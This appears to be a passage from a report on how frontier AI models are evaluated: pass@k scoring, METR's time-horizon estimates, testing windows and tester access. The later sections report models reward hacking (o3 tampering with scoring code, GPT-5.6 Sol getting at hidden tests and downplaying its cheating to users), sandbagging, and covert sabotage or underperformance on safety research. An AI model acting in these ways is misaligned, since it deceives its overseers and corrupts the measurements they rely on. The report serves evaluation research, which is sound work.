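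Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it aimed to reduce in a future release. It did not mention METR's number. In the autonomy section of its card for the next generation, Claude 4, Anthropic listed several other tests of AI research, but not RE-Bench.

Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for this. Stein-Perlman also said that METR's way of reporting results looked complicated and might partly explain the difference.

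In its evaluation of DeepSeek-V3, METR based RE-Bench scores on the model's best run, whereas Anthropic appears to have averaged single runs. METR gave the model a total time budget and split it into short runs, so two 30-minute runs counted as one hour of work and 16 counted as eight hours. It used other splits and scaffolds for other models, but whenever there was more than one run, the score was the best of them. METR left out one of the seven tasks because models could do well on it by guessing lucky numbers, which repeated attempts would reward unfairly.

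The difference between average and best-of-four scoring could alone produce a gap as large as the disputed 0.30. If a model scores 0.8 in a quarter of its runs and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.20. The chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, so the average best score from four runs is 0.8 × 0.68, or about 0.55. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has published the runs that would show whether Claude's results looked like this. The disputed gap could come mostly from the scoring, mostly from METR's better scaffold, or from both.

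The discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's engineers elicited the model poorly, but good evidence that 0.24 understated what a user could get from it. A user who can measure how fast a program runs can also run the model several times and keep the fastest program. METR's number also makes the comparison with people less reassuring. Human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours on RE-Bench, so a score of 1 was well above typical expert work. The older Claude's 0.51 was about 80% of the human average, although the two figures cover slightly different tasks.

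### Calculating pass@k

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives 0.65 for ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each. But testers never know *p* exactly. They have *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded, and they usually estimate pass@k as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the runs, and 43,758 of them miss both successes. The estimate of pass@10 is 1 − 0.24, or 0.76.

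The observed success rate is again 10%, but the pass@10 estimate is 0.76, not 0.65. If the true rate is 10% and testers repeat the whole 20-run experiment many times, their estimates will average 0.65, but a single experiment can be far off. One success in 20 runs gives an estimate of 0.50, and three give 0.89. About 12% of the time, the model will fail all 20 runs and the estimate will be 0. Testers therefore need many more runs than the number of attempts they want to credit.

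Calculating pass@10 from single-attempt success rates also requires separate results for each task. Imagine a test with ten tasks and an average success rate of 10%. If the model has a 10% chance on every task, its pass@10 is about 65%. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, its pass@10 is still 10%, because more attempts don't help. Applying the formula to the average success rate gives the highest possible pass@10, and the average itself is the lowest.

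### From 0.15 to 0.72, and from ten attempts to one

According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt per task on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

If the tasks were pass/fail and equally difficult, raising the score from 0.15 to 0.72 would take about eight attempts at each task, and more if their difficulty varied. The model must also have had some chance of success on at least 72% of the tasks, so the low average did not mean that most of them were beyond it. If the test gave partial credit, as RE-Bench does, this calculation does not apply and the result depends on how widely the runs varied. In both cases the recalculation changed the score but not the model, and a reader who saw only 0.15 would have had a very different idea of what the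 model could do.

Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, it instead used averages over single attempts for its main software engineering test. The test has 42 problems that would each take a person more than an hour. The model solved an average of 9.65 of them, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%.

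Under the old rule, the result could have been anywhere from 23% to 93%. Anthropic published only the average, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have passed. Another Anthropic test allows the conversion because it has only one task, removing near-duplicate entries from a file. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), below the 20% threshold Anthropic had set. The same trials give an estimated pass@10 of 82%.

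The 20% threshold partly serves the purpose of the ten-attempt rule, because a model can meet it without succeeding most of the time. The 50% threshold for software engineering allows less room for a model that could soon improve. Anthropic's reason for it was that the model should do these tasks "reliably", which is a stricter requirement than doing them occasionally.

### When one attempt is the fair measure

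The right number of attempts depends mostly on whether the user can tell a success from a failure, and on the consequences of a failure. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can let a model try a hundred times and see whether the program crashes. For this kind of work, a single-attempt score understates the threat. Anthropic followed this logic in the same card, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 30 attempts at most of its hacking challenges.

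Repeated attempts help less when a novice asks a model how to fix a failed virology experiment. Ten different answers may include the right one, but the novice might not recognise it, and testing each could take weeks. Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds is also misleading on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among five options gives a pass@10 of 89%. In an attack on a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, so the first few tries matter more than later ones.

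Reliability matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten in 35% of runs. If someone checks every step and lets the model retry once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% of the time. METR measures time horizons at a success rate of 50%, but it noted in its report on DeepSeek-V3 that AI research might require higher reliability. At a success rate of 80%, none of the models it compared could handle tasks longer than 20 minutes.

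Stein-Perlman argues that companies should allow several attempts on AI research tasks, because in practice users often get many tries or can easily pick the best output. This is convincing for tasks like those in RE-Bench, where a program can measure the result, but less so for choosing which experiment to run, since the researcher may learn only months later whether the choice was good. Publishing both the single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores, along with the number of runs for each task, would let readers judge, and it would take almost no extra work for a developer that has already done the runs.

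### How much newer models gain

By 2025, most developers gave their models tools and room to reason, so improving the setup helped less than it had with GPT-4 Turbo, but the effects were still sometimes large. With standard hacking tools and up to 30 attempts per challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four of Anthropic's network challenges. Anthropic also tested it on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, using specialised software that handled the low-level steps of an attack. In two of the three, the model extracted all the target data within five attempts. Because the tasks were different, the comparison does not measure the software's effect precisely, and Anthropic noted that the software did not yet work outside these scenarios. The results still suggest that the model could plan an attack it was unable to carry out with ordinary tools.

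Giving a model more time or tokens has a less consistent effect. DeepSeek-V3's score on RE-Bench kept rising with more time, and in 16 hours it roughly matched the score OpenAI's o1 reached in one hour. In a later study of six Chinese models, METR capped each run at 2 million or 8 million tokens, depending on the model, and expected only one of them to benefit much from more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on only one of four tests of laboratory skills when Anthropic let it think for longer.

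Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the model scored 74.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, in its best setup with a single agent and 82.1% when several agents worked together. Working together, the agents had almost a third fewer failures. BrowseComp is not a test of dangerous capabilities, and a team of agents may use more computing power, so the gain may not come from the division of labour alone.

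Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) attempt a more general estimate in *Frontier Lag*. They use published results on a software engineering test to illustrate how much of a model's score remains in a weaker setup, and estimate 53% without a good scaffold and 69% without tools. Both comparisons also switch models, as the researchers point out, and the switch to an older or weaker model probably makes the setup look more important than it is. The figures are therefore more useful as a warning that a weak setup can lower scores than as a correction to the scores in a system card.

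Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to elicitation. In January 2026, METR changed its testing infrastructure and added tasks, and its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 had earlier fallen from slightly over 30 minutes to about 18 minutes when METR used the same type of scaffold with a different set of tasks. The uncertainty range for the lower estimate included the higher one. Anthropic's infrastructure explanation in the RE-Bench case was therefore plausible, but changes of this size would not explain a score that more than doubled.

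Better elicitation can now add little to the strongest models' scores on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which converts METR's results to pass or fail, reports 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Opus 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the partial-credit scores of 0.24 and 0.51, but they show that the benchmark is close to saturation for the strongest models. The setup matters more on harder tests, where models still fail often and developers are most likely to cite those failures as evidence of safety.

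Even careful testers find it hard to say how much of a model's capability they have missed. METR put extra work into its scaffold for o1-preview and still could not confidently set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. In the summary of its DeepSeek-V3 report, METR speculated that much more elicitation, including fine-tuning the model to act as an agent, would not change the results significantly. But later in the report, it wrote that basic training of that kind could significantly increase the model's abilities.

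## When models cheat on tests or recognise them

Better tools and more attempts can raise a score without making it a better measure of ability. A model may exploit a flaw in the test and earn points for a task it didn't do. It may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Extra elicitation fixes neither problem, and longer runs give a model more chances to find a flaw.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

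In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts a run as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In some cases, the model obtained hidden tests or information about the expected answer.

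METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated Sol's time horizon in two other ways.

| How cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's, so Sol was not the leading model by METR's usual rule.

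The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's time horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success declines. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 91 hours. If the model completes 75% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the curve falls to 50% at 256 hours. Five percentage points on the longest tasks nearly triple the estimate, and both results lie far beyond any task the model attempted. METR's real suite has few long tasks. According to METR (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so a handful of disputed runs can move the result a long way.

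### Why each rule gives a biased result

A model might attempt a long task ten times, solving it honestly in three runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers drop those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. As with refusals, nobody knows how the model would have done without cheating in the four runs where it cheated.

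Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. But a model may cheat on a problem it could have solved, which makes the estimate of its capability too low. The estimate still isn't a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that testers miss counts as success.

Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Finding a hidden answer takes some skill, which might matter in a test of hacking, but it is a different skill from building the software. This rule gives the highest estimate, at over 270 hours, but that is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The estimate is therefore doubtful even as the upper bound that a developer needs to rule out a capability.

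Dropping the runs in which the model cheated would be fair if it cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that affect the curve most. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

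METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities had led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

This conclusion is plausible, but it is less independent than a successful measurement would have been. METR's summary, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, does not name the benchmarks, so readers can't check whether cheating affected those scores too. OpenAI faced the same problem in its own tests. In one, the model must improve another model through further training, and a grading model gives zero to any run it classifies as cheating. METR usually applies the same rule, which can understate ability in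 both cases.

The trend also provides uncertain support, because a test is meant to show whether a new model departs from it. In METR's 2025 evaluation, o3 exceeded METR's projections from earlier models.

METR also ruled out less than OpenAI did. OpenAI judged Sol to be below High, the lower of its two thresholds, while METR ruled out only Critical. In the system card, OpenAI reports that cheating made the time horizon unreliable but gives none of the three estimates, so readers have to go to METR's page to learn how far apart they were.

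OpenAI suggested that the cheating might come from better instruction following and from training meant to make the model more persistent. This fits its internal finding that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. But the same card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Neither organisation's result gives a general rate for Sol, because the institute used different tasks from METR, and METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

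### Cheating by o3

METR also found cheating when it evaluated o3 in April 2025, but it could still estimate a time horizon. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that METR detected attempts to cheat in about 1% of runs. Cheating was much more common on some tasks. On one RE-Bench task, in which the model had to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored successful cheating as zero and put o3's time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes. Because cheating was rare overall, scoring it differently would probably have changed the estimate much less than it did for Sol.

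Researchers commonly call such cheating reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one RE-Bench task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. This may be because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also be harder, and METR used a different scaffold. If the scoring function is the reason, testers face a trade-off, because letting a model see how its work will be scored can help it improve the work but can also show it where the scoring is weak.

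On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction had almost no effect. When METR presented the same task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. It often seemed to understand that this was wrong. When asked ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The people who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. METR added that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few had used them.

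### Finding and preventing cheating

Testers can only correct for cheating that they detect. To find cheating by o3, METR looked for implausibly high scores and had another model read the transcripts. Staff then checked suspicious runs by hand.

METR compared the two methods on a set of runs by an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases, the search for high scores found one more, and the monitoring model found another two. If the methods worked independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six cases, one more than the five they found. The numbers are tiny, and both methods probably tend to catch the most obvious cases, so they could have missed more than one.

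Cheating may also be getting harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute gave Sol machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to find out what it would do when it had a reason to cheat. In some cases it took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 did to avoid the checks it expected. In its reasoning it described what it was doing as cheating, but it often played this down or left it out of its messages to the user. Testers who see only a model's answers could miss this, though METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning.

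METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. But even poor monitoring catches obvious cases, so catching them is only weak evidence that OpenAI would notice misbehaviour a model hides. METR accepts part of this objection, writing that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

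Another approach is to repair the tests. In January 2026, METR revised or removed some tasks because they were easy to exploit, but Sol still found ways to cheat on the revised suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs did not consider any of them useful.

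Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, and a model can't alter scoring code when a human judges its work. However, METR warned in 2025 that a model might learn to convince a judge that its work was good instead of doing what the user wanted. As with other tests, a low score from a human judge may also reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

### Sandbagging

Cheating usually makes a score too high, while sandbagging, or deliberately performing worse to hide an ability, makes it too low. A score that is too low is the more dangerous error when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a capability. Sandbagging is also harder to correct for than open refusal, because testers can count refusals but a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

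To sandbag, a model must both recognise the test and have some reason to do badly. Much of the published evidence on Sol concerns only recognition, and comes from alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Sol's outputs mentioned recognising an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the lower rate could mean either that Sol recognises tests less often or that its recognition is less visible.

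Recognising the test directly undermines an alignment test, because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be observed will pass. The effect on a capability test is less predictable. METR thinks its tasks probably resemble the ones developers train models to score highly on, so a model that recognises one may try harder or cheat.

OpenAI also tracks what it calls metagaming, when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment-related tests, but very rarely when OpenAI had it respond to real past conversations. OpenAI says this reasoning can be a more direct threat in a test of programming ability, where a model might think about the grader's checks instead of the problem.

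Apollo tested Sol for sandbagging by giving it an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. In another of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. Both o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged in Apollo's tests, but Apollo had given them a goal and strongly pushed them to follow it. These results therefore show what the models could do under pressure rather than what they did in ordinary capability tests.

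Neither METR nor Apollo reported that sandbagging had lowered o3's or Sol's score on a pre-release test of dangerous capabilities. This is moderately reassuring for Sol, because the UK AI Security Institute could read its full reasoning and judged that Sol could not yet reliably keep up subtle hidden strategies without detection. The evidence on o3 is weaker. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's outputs, but said sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable there.

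The closest evidence of real underperformance comes from safety research. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed case in which Sol sabotaged such work unprompted. When the institute placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it did not tell the user. By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) had reported in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's newer model did hold back on this kind of work, and called the discovery extremely alarming.

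That is evidence of covert underperformance, though not on tests of biology or hacking. It could matter more for judging how well models can do AI research. OpenAI's debugging test for GPT-5.6, part of its assessment of AI self-improvement, includes six tasks on finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments. A model that held back on these tasks would appear less capable of AI research than it was.

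METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already warned that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and described improvements to METR's automated monitors for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. After its work on o3, METR had also suggested testing models for sandbagging and evaluating them during development. Testers could then see whether a model's score on dangerous tasks fell during training while its related skills improved. Such a drop would be a reason to investigate, and testing only the finished model would not reveal it.

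## How much time and access outside testers received

Partner evaluators usually receive a model when it is finished or nearly finished, and they often have only a week or two to test it. How much they learn depends on how much time they get, what they can see or change inside the model, and what the developer tells them about it. More of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another. For example, a tester who has a month with a model that refuses biology questions will learn its refusal rate precisely, but not how well it could answer them.

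### From first access to release

Testers first have to connect the model to their own software, which can cause trouble even for an experienced team. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI's interface could not return several candidate responses to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then.

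The tester then runs the tasks, many in parallel, and people read the failures. A failed run may reflect the model's limits, a weak scaffold or a broken task, and the score doesn't show which. METR reviewed many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Some tasks in the suite were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model did not have. Excluding those seven raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's also rose by 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR warned that the correction is biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

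If the scaffold is the problem, the tester changes it and reruns the tasks. METR tried two alternatives to its usual scaffold, including OpenAI's own Codex software. Both seemed to do worse, but METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks and did not complete a direct comparison during the assessment. After testing, the tester still has to write a report, which the developer usually reviews.

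Setup and writing the report take about the same time however long the testing window is, so testers spend almost all of any extra days finding and fixing failures. If setup and the report each take two working days, and each round of running tests, reading the results and fixing failures takes three, a ten-day window allows two rounds and a twenty-day window allows five.

Secrecy probably slows this work further. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but it also prevents researchers from asking colleagues outside the project about a puzzling result.

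### METR's two weeks with o1-preview

METR's testing of o1-preview, the early version of o1, shows how a short testing period can leave the results inconclusive. According to OpenAI's (2024) system card, published on 12 September, METR received an early version of the model on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August, and o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, so it had two weeks with the early version but only six days with o1-preview.

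With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models on METR's tasks. It seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback, although it wrote good plans and was better than public models at producing code in a single step. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths, in one version by having the new models advise other models instead of acting alone, and in another by having o1-preview choose among several options at each step. The adapted agents performed about as well as the best public model METR had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with METR's basic scaffold. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so its poor first result was mostly due to a mismatch between the model and the scaffold.

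METR then stated that it could not confidently set an upper bound on the models' capabilities. Their reasoning and planning looked strong, and a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR thought only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits of the models. It expected more computing time or a little fine-tuning to raise the results further.

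If a tester improves the setup several times and the score stops rising, that is some evidence that *m*, the amount better elicitation could still add, is small. METR's results provided no such evidence. However, the fixable failures don't show how large *m* was, because a failure that looks fixable may be hard to fix or may hide a second failure.

OpenAI printed METR's statement in the card and rated both models a low risk for autonomy. METR's scores did not contradict that rating, but they couldn't rule out much either. Even after the changes, o1-preview did not beat the best public model, although slow responses from OpenAI's servers made that comparison imprecise. It made significant progress on only two of seven difficult AI research tasks. Apollo Research's results were similarly limited. Apollo tested the models for scheming, meaning that a model games its overseers to reach a goal,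 and believed that o1-preview could not scheme in a way that led to catastrophe. But it had used basic agents with "modest capability elicitation effort", and it said that current tests could not definitively rule out such scheming.

Starting earlier would have given METR more time, but with a less capable model. When OpenAI tested o1-preview on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, a near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. A tester who spends a month on an early checkpoint needs at least a few days with the final model to check whether the results still hold.

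### The o3 window and the Financial Times report

OpenAI says METR tested o3 and o4-mini for 15 days in spring 2025, while The Decoder reports three weeks. The two accounts probably describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR again worked on earlier checkpoints, although OpenAI says it also gave outside testers the launch candidates. OpenAI shared some of its internal results with METR and helped METR interpret its own test results.

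METR attached a similar caveat to the results. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it worked "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation could raise the scores. This was especially important because the measured time horizon already exceeded METR's projections, and an underestimate could have hidden a larger break from the trend.

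Shortly before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time safety evaluators had to test new models to days, sometimes less than a week, from six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarises the report. One current tester called the change reckless and argued that more capable models required more caution. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

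Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI credited automated testing for the gain in efficiency. Automation saves time when a company reruns a fixed set of questions on each new checkpoint, which could explain some of the fall from six months. It helps less when the tests need to be adapted to the model. METR's first tests of o1-preview ran without much trouble but gave a misleadingly low score, and people had to notice the problem and change the scaffold.

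METR had 15 days to test o3, while some testers described having "less than a week". Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI worked with several groups and could have given each a different amount of time. The drop from six months for GPT-4 to one week is only a rough measure of how much less work testers did, because by 2025 they had better tools and could reuse tests. But they still had no quick way to elicit the capabilities of a new kind of model, as METR's caveats on both o1-preview and o3 show.

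### A scale for access

By 2026, companies and testers were using the word "access" for very different arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common way to describe them. It rates access to the model, information about the model, and time separately, then combines the ratings into three levels.

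Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. They may also receive the model's reasoning, a helpful-only version, or a version without the filters that screen users' messages. Grey-box access lets them do some fine-tuning, change how the model chooses its words, or see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access lets testers see the model's internal calculations and train it however they choose.

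Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers has to ask repeatedly, and after 100 tries the estimate still has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points. A tester who sees the probabilities can get the 60% from a single response, unless the model reasons before answering. In that case, each line of reasoning may lead to different probabilities, so the tester has to sample repeatedly again.

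Fine-tuning and white-box access address problems that more time can't solve. A model that deliberately answers wrongly will keep doing so however long testing lasts, but training it on the task may bring out the ability, and its internal activity may show signs of the deception. Charnock and colleagues note that, in open models, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that testers missed when they could see only inputs and outputs.

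A developer can share information with outside testers about the training data, the released product's tools and settings, its own test results, and its safeguards. At a minimum, it can answer yes-or-no questions about its test results, such as whether any of them contradict the tester's. A description of its methods and sample sizes is more useful, and full disclosure would include the reports and transcripts. Transcripts would show, for instance, whether a low score came from the model's own errors or from a scaffold that kept crashing.

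The three access levels match terms in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not precisely define "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reasoning, checkpoints and helpful-only versions | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
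| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities | Substantial in some areas | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The code treats 20 days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that testers often had much less time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They cite the joint test of o1 by the US and UK government institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) to support the view that more time could produce clearer conclusions.

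Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on public information and that the code can be read in other ways. The link between AL1 and "best practice" also seems generous to the industry, because if most testers get one to three weeks, a 20-day minimum is closer to the code's standard than to what companies do.

### Reasons to limit access

Companies have some good reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and one who can fine-tune the model and study its filters learns how to defeat those filters. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Testers who work for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

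Testers are also targets for theft. An August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure systematically. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks. Testers can run grey-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and they can do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices. Security is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold probabilities or supervised fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is already achievable.

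None of these measures shortens the wait, however, and time may be the hardest thing for a company to give. A 20-day testing window can delay a release or force testers to begin with a version that changes before launch. A company can reduce this conflict by giving testers early checkpoints to prepare with, then several more days with the final model.

### What named testers received

The best-documented arrangements of 2026 gave testers more information than those of 2024, but not much more time. METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before reporting on it on 1 September, using an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member who studies AI research capabilities. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on this information and earlier trends, and supplemented them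 with its own tests.

For its report on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, METR again had ten business days. It ran only five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's system card says that external testing produced findings consistent with the company's own verdict on AI research. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could easily take Anthropic's to mean that outside testers had checked the threshold.

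| Tester and model | Window | Version | What the tester could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-preview (2024) | 14 days, 6 of them with o1-preview itself | Early version, then o1-preview | Model outputs through an interface |
| METR, o3 (2025) | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Some internal test results |
| Irregular, o3 (2025) | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidate | Early model access for hacking tests |
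| US and UK institutes, o3 (2025) | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidate | For the UK institute, also an early version of the safeguards |
| Apollo and UK institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Less than a week | Before release | Black-box access |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 to 9 April | Two checkpoints | Filters off, trained refusals still on |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not given | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Raw reasoning, questionnaire answers, setup guide |
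| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 (reported September 2026) | 10 business days | Before release | Visible reasoning, 212 scores, questionnaire, interview |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 (reported September 2026) | 10 business days | Before release | Interface access for five tasks |

Irregular, a security company, was still called Pattern Labs when it tested o3.

Every testing window in the table is shorter than AL1's 20 business days. On access to the model, METR's test of Sol comes close to AL1, because OpenAI supplied the raw reasoning and a version that dealt with refusals. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 does not, because SecureBio only had versions with refusals, which obstructed some of its tasks. Some government tests have reached AL2 for safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and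 where they are weak. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

A longer testing window would not have solved every problem. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR (2026) could not set the bound. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Unlike the o1-preview evaluation, where METR lacked time to improve the scaffold, this one was limited by a shortage of sufficiently hard tests, most of which testers have to build before the model arrives.

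### Assurances in place of tests

Testers sometimes ask the developer for assurances about things they can't check themselves. METR introduced an assurance checklist with its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 and reported that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in the results (METR, 2025). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had shared any tool or elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

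These statements are useful because they cover things that prompting the model would not reveal. They also give the developer a reason to check, and a false answer would be much harder to excuse than silence. But METR assumed the statements were true and did not verify them independently. The statement about elicitation covers only techniques that OpenAI already knew. If OpenAI had under-elicited its own model, it could have answered honestly and METR's scores could still have been too low.

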